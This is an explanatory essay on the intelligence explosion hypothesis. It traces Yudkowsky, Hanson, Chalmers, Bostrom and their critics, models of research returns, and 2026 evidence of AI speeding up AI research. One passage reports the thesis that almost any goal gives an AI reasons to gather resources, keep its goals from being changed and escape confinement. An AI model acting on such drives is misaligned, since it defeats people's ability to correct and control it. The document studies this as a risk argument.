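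He later stopped expecting hardware speed to matter much. Chips had almost stopped getting faster at running steps in sequence in 2004, and an AI that wanted more computing power quickly would spread to existing computers rather than wait years for a new factory. His main reason was that he expected better algorithms to matter more. This idea was behind seed AI, which he worked out in *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998) and *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001). In 2000, he founded the institute that was meant to build a seed AI, together with Brian and Sabine Atkins. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a long paper he wrote in 2002, proposed a design for such a mind in layers, from program code up through the senses and concepts to deliberate thought.

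Rewriting one's own design differs from getting bigger and from everything people have done so far. Farming, science and computers each made later inventions easier, but the brains that did the inventing stayed much the same, because people could not use these gains to give themselves faster neurons or a better prefrontal cortex. An AI could use its gains to improve the intelligence that produces them.

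However, a program's ability to rewrite itself is not enough for an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky gives the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. It can do this to itself, but the result is a faster compiler that makes the same changes as before, so running it on itself again gains almost nothing.

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, because he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out for itself what was right. He gave up that belief in the early 2000s. He had already begun to write about "Friendly AI", meaning AI deliberately designed to have goals that are good for people, in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He presented the case to a wider readership in a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited.

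The 2013 paper sets out the argument in four theses. First, an AI might become more capable too fast for people to restrain it, so the goals of the first AI to strongly improve itself could largely determine the future. Second, intelligence does not determine those goals, since a system that is excellent at predicting which actions lead to more paperclips can take those actions. Third, human values are complicated, and an instruction such as "make people happy" leaves most of them out. Fourth, almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire matter and energy and to keep its goals from being changed. Yudkowsky credits this last thesis to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and to Bostrom. It gives a confined AI a motive to escape, which Vinge's prisoner lacked, because a confined machine can pursue few goals well.

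Good had already asked in 1959 for machines that aim to serve human beings. Yudkowsky added reasons to think that machines will not have this aim by default, and that a simple instruction will not give it to them. He also accepted part of Vinge's point about competition. A project that insists on proving each self-modification safe will be slower than rivals that do not, which he called a significant handicap. The urgency of the problem depends on the first thesis, because if machines improved slowly, people might have time to notice a badly chosen goal and correct it.

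### Intelligence as optimization

Good never defined intelligence precisely, beyond calling it whatever clever people have. Yudkowsky defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here is the ability to steer events towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, as Deep Blue steers a chess game towards winning positions. In a 2008 blog post he proposed measuring optimization by how few of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. If one in 1,024 is, the process has shown ten bits of optimization, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

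The words "cross-domain" and "efficient" rule out cases that Yudkowsky did not want to count as intelligence. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but an engineer can work across both domains by studying each and designing a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also works across domains, producing eyes as well as poisons, but it is inefficient because it uses a vast amount of trial and error.

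This definition puts evolution, human engineers and AI systems on one scale, as processes that search for good designs using different amounts of resources, so Yudkowsky could use the history of one as evidence about another. He admitted that the scale is hard to apply, since nobody can tell from the historical record how small a target an inventor hit. To discuss an explosion, he was content to point at the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" and leave the exact definition open.

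### The debate with Robin Hanson

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the most sustained challenge to Yudkowsky's argument in a series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Hanson counted about four occasions on which growth had jumped to a much faster rate, with the arrival of animal brains some 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. He thought another jump was perhaps due, after which the economy would double in a week to a month instead of about fifteen years. But he expected the gains to be spread across the whole economy, while Yudkowsky expected one project to get far ahead of everyone else.

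Hanson made his case with an imaginary company called UberTool. Tools often help to improve other tools, sometimes in a circle, and occasionally a set of them improves very quickly together. UberTool claims to have found such a set. It plans to sell little and share almost nothing while its tools improve one another, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries at once. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance, since such bursts of improvement normally run out. He saw Yudkowsky's AI project as the same kind of plan, and thought nobody would fund it if it made anything other than minds.

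He also gave a real example. In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse, set out to build tools that would make his own team better at building tools. The tools were excellent, but they did not set off runaway improvement. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because the tools helped people work but left their brains unchanged. This difference is real, so Engelbart's failure need not count against a seed AI, but it gives no reason to think that a seed AI would succeed.

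The dispute over locality is about whether one AI project's improvements will spread to others. In Yudkowsky's later account, hominids drew ever further ahead of chimpanzees because their genes could not cross to the other species, whereas China can catch up with richer countries by importing what they already know. Early AI projects may use such different designs that improvements in one are useless to another, and their owners may keep the improvements secret. A lead of seven days could then become decisive if the last stages go fast enough. Hanson expected AIs to resemble one another and trade their improvements, for the same reason that Stephen King sells his novels instead of keeping them to himself. Chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code, which made Yudkowsky take Hanson's scenario more seriously, though he still leaned towards the view that improvements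 would stay local.

They also disagreed about what kind of improvement matters. Hanson's models featured emulations of human brains, which their owners could copy in any number. Yudkowsky thought that adding minds would achieve less than making them larger or faster, and that designing them better would achieve the most, since no number of chimpanzees adds up to a human scientist. Hanson answered that leaving these effects out of a model did not mean he thought them negligible. As evidence that numbers help little, Yudkowsky cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" that chose each move by a vote of about 5,000 people. He added in a footnote that Kasparov had apparently been reading his opponents' discussions during the game, while they had no access to his thoughts, which removes much of the example's force.

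Their disagreement rested partly on a dispute about method. Hanson favoured the "outside view", which forecasts an event from the record of similar events, not from the details of the case, because psychologists have found that people who think through the details of a project tend to be too optimistic. Yudkowsky appealed to the economist Robert Lucas, who had argued in 1976 that a past regularity may fail once its underlying causes change. Yudkowsky argued that a trend that depends on human brains is likewise a poor guide to a world where the brains improve. He also complained that everyone who took the outside view chose a different class of similar events. Kurzweil chose computer chips, Hanson chose economic revolutions, and another writer chose prophecies of a new world, which have never come true.

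Hanson's demand for ideas that have already worked on familiar problems is reasonable, and Yudkowsky granted that complicated models are hard to fit to little data. But Hanson's own forecast rests on about four events, spaced from hundreds of millions of years to thousands of years apart, which is thin support for a doubling time of a week to a month. The two debated again, live, in 2011 and did not settle the matter.

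### What counts as evidence?

In 2010 Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, surveyed the mathematical models of rapid technological growth and found a "notable lack" of any that described an intelligence explosion. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tries to say what such a model would have to contain, but he doesn't provide one. He asks how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are and how long each round takes.

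Yudkowsky used a nuclear reactor to illustrate why the timing matters, though he noted that uranium is not intelligent. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, as fission products broke down. Without them, each neutron would have led to only 0.9946 more, and the reaction would have died away. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI can reinvest quickly by rewriting software or renting more computers, while building a chip factory takes longer. In Yudkowsky's hard takeoff, the AI gets very far on quick reinvestments alone.

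He then looked for evidence about the size of the returns, starting with human evolution. By his dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each gain in intelligence required ten times as much selection as the last, the second interval should have been far longer than the first. An obvious objection is that these are just named points in the fossil record, and nobody has shown that the two gains in intelligence were equally large.

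Yudkowsky's second argument is based on brain size. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let a smaller brain do the same thinking on 19 per cent, and more thinking brought the animal little benefit, its descendants would keep the saving and have smaller brains. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that better brain "software" made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists see the same effect in lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light in total.

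Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger over time, which could hide falling returns. Yudkowsky answered with a standard result from genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 768 generations. If the benefit of each new mutation had become very small, most would have vanished and the rest would have spread too slowly for evolution to continue at the pace it did.

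A harder objection is that humans may owe their success to thresholds that a species can cross only once, such as language, which lets knowledge build up over generations. Yudkowsky found it implausible that such a young species has crossed all of them, but conceded that growth records can hardly confirm or refute the idea. The evolutionary evidence at best concerns returns up to the human level. He presumed, reasonably but without observational evidence, that the difficulty does not rise sharply just above that level, because there is no known reason it should.

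Yudkowsky then asked what happens when an intelligence redesigns itself. Evolution acted on brains from outside, with roughly constant pressure, whereas a self-improving AI can put more effort into the work as it becomes more intelligent. If its intelligence is proportional to the total effort spent improving it, and its rate of effort is proportional to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially. With constant outside effort, the same returns would produce only linear growth. If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of total effort, the AI keeps improving but ever more slowly.

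Computer chess provides evidence for both cases. For a given program, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points, so steady progress requires exponentially growing hardware. Better programming raised ratings much more. Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations per second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of that computing speed. However, people wrote the better program, so the comparison shows that the software could be improved but is little evidence about whether an AI could have found the improvements.

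The history of hardware is just as mixed. Intel has had to spend exponentially more on each generation of chips, but their power has doubled faster than the cost of developing them. The record looks worse for science as a whole. The number of papers doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He mostly blamed the way people organize science, though he acknowledged that the sociology of science was not his field. If he is wrong and scientific problems are getting harder, an AI would face that difficulty too.

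Yudkowsky concluded that no single law of returns covers all these cases, and that a good theory would have to explain them together. He did not claim to know when an explosion would happen. He saw "very little way" to estimate whether extra hardware alone could set one off, and he guessed that an explosion, once started, could take anywhere from seconds to years to produce superintelligence.

Yudkowsky was also unsure how capable the first machine must be to start an intelligence explosion, but he was confident that Good had required too much, since a machine could improve AI without surpassing everyone at everything. His upper limit was a mind like John von Neumann's, running fast and in many copies, because if that could not build something better than itself, people could not either. His lower limit was something a little better than an optimizing compiler. He placed his estimate between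 the two and said that it rested mostly on ignorance.

### Into academic writing

Chalmers gave the argument its first prominent treatment by a professional philosopher. He presented it in 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and published an article on it in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. He turned Good's short inference into numbered premises, so critics could dispute each one separately. The journal then printed a large set of responses, and Chalmers replied to them in 2012.

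Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote a survey for the Springer collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. They start from human-level AI instead of Good's ultraintelligent machine, and ask how likely it is to lead fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. They list earlier discussions of the idea, including those by Turing, Good, Solomonoff, Vinge and Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser and Salamon both worked at Yudkowsky's institute, so their chapter is better evidence that the argument had found an academic publisher than that outside scholars had accepted it.

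Bostrom brought the argument the most readers with *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014). He defined the rate of improvement in a system's intelligence as optimization power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", which is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, optimization power grows with its intelligence, so improvement speeds up unless recalcitrance grows at least as fast. This is a shorter form of Yudkowsky's question about returns, and Bostrom had no measurement of recalcitrance either.

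### Yudkowsky's later position

Yudkowsky has become much more pessimistic about the outcome. In 2013 he wrote that a hard takeoff is not inevitably good or bad, and that people should be able to build a Friendly AI, though with great difficulty. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, argue that if anybody builds superintelligence with methods like the present ones, everyone will die. They call for an international halt to its development. Yudkowsky's pessimism is about whether people will build a Friendly AI in time.

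The book describes modern AI systems as grown more than built. Engineers write the procedure that trains a system, but the system's abilities lie in billions of numbers adjusted by that procedure, and nobody can read those numbers as a plan. Such a system is unlike the seed AI of 2001, which was supposed to understand and edit its own code. A modern system might still do AI research and train a better successor, which would be closer to the loop Good described in 1965.

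Commentators also attribute to Yudkowsky the view that ordinary improvement by people may produce a large leap before any self-improvement begins. He moved toward this view in 2017, when he wrote about AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program. After three days of playing Go against itself, it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. People had designed the learning method and the program had not redesigned itself, yet progress was faster than Yudkowsky had expected. He concluded that reality was further from Hanson's position than his own view was. Hanson replied that mastering a single board game is little evidence of how hard it is to build a mind that can do everything.

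The 2013 paper had already allowed for something similar. In one of its scenarios, human researchers do almost all the work of developing an AI until it can do computer science about as well as people. If they can take it further, the argument that AI is dangerous no longer depends on an intelligence explosion. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be just as dangerous if people had designed every improvement.

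## Does the argument go through?

Good's premises imply that a better machine would be built, but not that an intelligence explosion would follow. An explosion also requires the improvements to continue, and to be large enough and arrive fast enough for progress to speed up. Good's premises would all hold even if a machine made its successor only 1 per cent better and left nothing further to improve.

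Recent authors build these conditions into their definitions. In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a system achieves a "recursive gain" if it helps build a next version that takes less effort to improve by a similar amount again, or that improves more with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue across a sequence of systems. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues quote Good's "unquestionably" and reply that even full automation of AI research need not produce an explosion, because new ideas may become harder to find or a scarce input may limit further improvement.

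### From AI to AI++

Chalmers supplied some of the missing steps in his 2010 article. His argument runs:

- There will be AI, a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
- If there is AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- If there is AI+, there will soon afterwards be AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
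- Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers used "soon afterwards" to mean within decades, and he allowed centuries for the arrival of AI itself. He added "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He therefore concluded only that AI++ would arrive if nothing prevented it. A treaty that halted AI development could prevent AI++ without refuting the argument, and local opposition to data centres could do the same. According to Cunningham and colleagues, such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

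The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust it to produce superhuman children. Brain emulation has the same weakness. Programming and machine learning look more promising. Since 2010, developers have obtained steadily more capable systems by training them with more computing power, which supports Chalmers. Cunningham and colleagues measure this on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. Their estimate implies that each doubling of computing power adds about 4.5 points, and the relationship has looked much the same across many orders of magnitude. The method is therefore extendible, but each further gain of 4.5 points requires twice as much computing power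 as the last.

The explosion occurs in the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers let δ be the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator, and supposed that each machine can create another that is more intelligent by at least δ. Enough repetitions will then reach any level of intelligence. To justify this supposition, he relied on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

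Chalmers pointed out several ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be much better at design. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The machines would then never be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original. If every generation instead gained 10 per cent, the fiftieth would be 117 times as intelligent as the original.

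He thought diminishing returns of this kind unlikely. He argued that a fairly small gap in ability between people, like the one between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents the computer or nothing of importance. This is suggestive, but Turing also built on the work of earlier logicians, and we can't estimate from his example what the next increase in ability would achieve.

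Critics also object that "general intelligence" is too vague for a 10 per cent increase in it to have a clear meaning. Chalmers held that the argument needs only some capacity that helps a system create systems with more of that capacity, provided that other useful abilities increase along with it. Skill at AI research might be such a capacity.

### When does growth run away?

The simplest version of the arithmetic is Yudkowsky's chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers k further improvements of the same size. The total approaches 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1.1, the total reaches about 1,164 after 50 rounds, counting the initial improvement as the first, and the fiftieth round adds about 107 of that. So a small increase in k, from slightly below 1 to slightly above it, changes a total that levels off into one that grows without limit.

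These sums do not involve time. Fifty rounds of a week each take less than a year, and fifty rounds of three months take more than twelve. To include time, let I be the intelligence of the machines and suppose that it grows at a rate of I raised to some power p:

dI/dt = Iᵖ.

Starting from I = 1, the results are:

| p | I at t = 1 | I at t = 1.9 | I at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 |
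| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | infinite |

With p = 0.5, smarter machines make faster absolute progress, but each doubling of intelligence takes longer than the last. With p = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With p = 1.5, the first three doublings take 0.59, 0.41 and 0.29 units of time, and infinitely many doublings take only two units in total. Good's premises are compatible with all three cases, so whether machines improve machines matters less than the value of p, which can be determined only from evidence.

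Economists usually start from a model in which research progress depends on research effort and past discoveries. In Ord's formulation, the computational efficiency of AI software, A, grows at a rate proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers may get less than twice as much done. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, any positive β makes growth slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency doubles the number that can run, so L is proportional to A. The exponent on A then becomes 1 + λ − β, which is greater than 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

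Growth accelerates if doubling the research effort eventually more than doubles efficiency. Ord notes that this describes a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion, because the research force grows by adding equally clever workers. He treats it as a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making themselves cleverer.

Physical limits would stop any real growth before the date at which the formula gives infinity. Ord points out that the time each generation takes to produce the next could stop it early. If this time never falls below three months, a year contains at most four generations. Even if they brought gains of tenfold, a hundredfold, a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold, the total after a year would be enormous but finite. A truly vertical rise requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, but an explosion in Good's sense doesn't, so a physical limit is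 a reason to doubt such an explosion only if machines are already close to that limit.

### Do new ideas become too hard to find?

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the claim about growth. He takes the hypothesis to require accelerating growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubles every two years. In one model that Bostrom used, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

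Thorstad thinks such claims need very strong evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known model published in 1960 predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's main objection is that research is like fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991 rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while the growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. In computer chips, research productivity fell by a factor of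 eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because the industry put in much more labour and money. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

The figures are good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but they do not show that a loop would stall. As *From Grind to Grasp* points out, progress can speed up even while each step takes more work, if the capacity for work grows faster still. In Thorstad's own example, effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings, over 43 years. Chips doubled about every two years, or about 21 times in that period, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of performance. That effort came from people, whose numbers grew slowly. If the chips themselves had supplied it, each doubling of performance would have led to several more.

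Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, use the same figure of about five for hardware, though they expect it to be lower if AI provides only the thinking and not the laboratories. For AI software they report an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for every doubling of research effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Acceleration requires a value above 1, and the range extends well to either side of that. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The reply shows that Thorstad was wrong to treat falling research productivity as nearly decisive, but it doesn't establish that software returns are high enough for acceleration.

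Thorstad also warns that a small decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of improvement. The estimates already include the declines researchers have encountered so far, but they cannot rule out a steeper one later. He is right that this risk matters more the further a forecast goes beyond present systems.

### Bottlenecks

A process with many parts can't go faster than its slowest part allows. If engineers make nine-tenths of a program run infinitely fast and leave the rest alone, the whole program becomes only ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Thorstad expects AI research to meet such bottlenecks repeatedly, because some algorithms may already be near their best possible performance and some physical constraints take time to overcome.

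A tenfold increase would still turn ten years of progress into one, so this kind of bottleneck allows an explosion that compresses years into months but rules out growth that continues to accelerate. Machines might also remove the bottleneck once it becomes the main obstacle. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company's model Claude produced so much code that human review became the slowest step. Anthropic then gave part of the reviewing to Claude as well, and estimates that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

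Computing power for experiments is harder to replace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work that never became part of a released model. An AI that thinks of ten times as many ideas cannot test them all on the same chips. It might choose better experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to measure how far extra thinking can substitute for extra computing, and its results were inconclusive.

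A related problem is that some algorithmic improvements make a large difference only when developers train very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as the available computing power can use them. Capabilities then stop rising until somebody builds more data centres, however many more algorithms the machines discover. The real relationship is presumably less extreme, but past algorithmic progress took place while computing power was also growing four- to fivefold a year, so it may overstate what software research could achieve without that growth.

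Bottlenecks could also produce a "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only one. Progress speeds up at first, but once the improved process needs almost no resources, the other accounts for nearly all the resources training still requires. Progress would then level off, although the early acceleration would have looked like the start of an explosion.

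### The difficulty of designing minds

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, science fiction writer and futurist Ramez Naam argues that the difficulty of such design problems grows much faster than the size of the things being designed. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet they still can't exactly simulate molecules of any significant size. Even their fastest approximate methods take an amount of computing proportional to N², where N is the size of the system.

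By analogy, he supposes that designing intelligence is also an N² problem. If people build an AI twice as intelligent as their whole team, that AI can design a successor only about 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41. The next gain is about 19 per cent, because the square root of 1.41 is about 1.19, and the gains keep shrinking. Together, they only double the intelligence of the first AI. Measured in doublings, this is the series with k = 0.5. The human team achieves one doubling, and the machines add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which add up to one more.

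The ceiling depends on the questionable assumption that the size of each gain depends on the size of the previous one. It is more natural to suppose that the size of a gain depends on how capable the designer is and how long it works. If the total work needed to reach intelligence I is proportional to I², as Naam proposes, and a machine of intelligence I works at a rate proportional to I, then intelligence rises at a constant rate, with neither an explosion nor a ceiling.

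More generally, if the work needed grows as Iᵇ and the rate of work grows as Iᵃ, then p = 1 + a − b, and growth runs away only if a is greater than b. Naam estimated one side of this comparison by analogy and assumed the other. The rate of work may grow much faster than intelligence, because a more intelligent machine can run faster, in more copies and with better methods.

His analogy with chemistry also has a problem. One of his examples of a persistently hard task was working out how proteins fold. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins with high accuracy without simulating the physics exactly, though it needed a large collection of protein structures determined by experiment. A problem's difficulty with one method is a poor guide to its difficulty with another, and nobody has shown that the difficulty of designing intelligence scales as N² or at any other rate.

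Naam adds that large companies are already more intelligent than any person and already improve the tools they think with. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and a vast number of processors to design better processors, yet the doubling time has stayed roughly constant. This is a good reason not to assume that every feedback loop explodes. But Intel's loop has always depended on human engineers, whose own thinking did not get faster with each new chip. The hypothesis is about what happens when the designers' thinking does get faster.

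### Software, chips and factories

An explosion could also involve more than AI systems improving their own software. In a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops. In the first, AI develops better software, including training algorithms and training data. In the second, it designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots obtain raw materials and build and run the factories that make the chips.

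Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research before chip design or factory building, because software research happens entirely on computers and AI companies can record every part of it. Chip design relies more on physical tests and on the experience of specialists at other firms, and building factories requires advanced robots. The feedback loops would probably start in that order, each adding to the earlier ones, which gives three types of explosion that each depend on more of the industry than the last. They estimate how long each added loop takes to have an effect, how likely progress is to accelerate after automation, and how far each loop could multiply "effective compute", a measure that combines better software with more and better hardware.

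| Type | What AI must improve | Delay in the newest loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Extra room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software explosion | software | about 3 months to train a new model | about 50% | 10¹³ times |
| AI-technology explosion | software and chip design | many months to produce the new chips | about 75% | a further 10⁶ times |
| Full-stack explosion | software, chip design and chip production | years to build factories | about 90% | a further 10⁵ times |

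The chances apply only if regulation, conflict and other human obstacles do not intervene. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add another factor of 10⁹. The authors say that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models. Software alone could therefore provide about four more such jumps, and better chips about two.

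These figures are the best available reply to Thorstad's worry about physical limits, although they are rough extrapolations, not measurements. An explosion could end in a plateau, as all growth does, and still leave machines far more capable than people. The classification also changes what would count as a refutation. If software improvements stopped after a factor of ten, a faster loop would have failed, but a slower one might still develop as AI took over chip design. The slower loop would be much less like a hard takeoff, because governments might have years to notice it and dozens of companies in several countries would have to take part.

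### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

In one sense the loop has already started. According to Anthropic's essay, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic reports these numbers about itself, and concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its model Mythos Preview as without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

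Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program run about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves.

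A test by METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, shows how much that matters. The test was based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already achieved a 33-fold speed-up through 82 successive improvements, and each further 1 per cent took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. The Decoder reports that METR gave the task to six AI models, with up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions.

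*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such systems to a robot that helps with an apple harvest by picking the low fruit. The two tests fit this comparison, since there were many easy improvements to find in Anthropic's program and few in the contest.

Choosing what to work on is another weak point. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models, including Mythos Preview, what they would have done next. A copy of Claude that could see how the work turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. In a longer project on whether a weak AI can supervise a stronger one, Claude agents designed all the experiments and closed 97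 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

None of this measures how fast AI itself is improving. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic did not find a sustained twofold acceleration. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives Anthropic's estimate as at least 1.5 times the earlier pace. Anthropic raised the figure to 1.7 in a later card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

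On 5 November 2026 METR published a more independent study. Its researchers had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data, staff and scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their finding that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's overall estimate as about double (plausible range 1.3 to 3). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

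The study has serious limitations, most of which METR stated itself. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

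Staff told METR in informal polls that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered the answers very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company as a whole had only about doubled its pace, as one would expect from bottlenecks. Under Amdahl's law, making 55 per cent of the work twelve times as fast doubles the overall pace, and making it infinitely fast would raise the pace only to 2.2 times the original.

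A doubling is also compatible with every value of p, because progress gets a boost when AI first takes over part of the research, whether or not the loop is strong enough to sustain it. Davidson and colleagues describe a case in which the pace jumps at automation and then falls back. To tell an explosion from such a boost, researchers would have to see the pace keep rising because the systems were improving, not just because laboratories were using them for more tasks.

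### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this directly by asking whether progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would accelerate with no growth in human labour or training compute. Their test multiplies three quantities: how much a given percentage increase in research effort improves AI software, how much that improvement raises capabilities, and how much the higher capabilities add to research effort. Progress accelerates on its own if the product exceeds 1.

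They take the first quantity to be 1, assuming that research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling each year. They get 6.5 for the second from the relationship between computing power and ECI scores. The third must then be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point has to make research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual return per point, the paper uses the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Scores rose by about 16 points over the same period, so each point added around 9 per cent (1.09^16 ≈ 4). On this calculation, the loop was too weak to sustain itself, even with gains that the staff probably overestimated. The paper suggests that the return per point is rising.

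Small changes in the inputs can reverse the result. The same paper lists a higher estimate of software progress, tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7 and make the reported 9 per cent enough. But if the staff's true gain was 1.5 times instead of four, each point added less than 3 per cent, and the loop was only about a sixth as strong as it needed to be. In an accompanying note from METR (2026), where Cunningham works, he and a co-author call the calibration "very loose". They do not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

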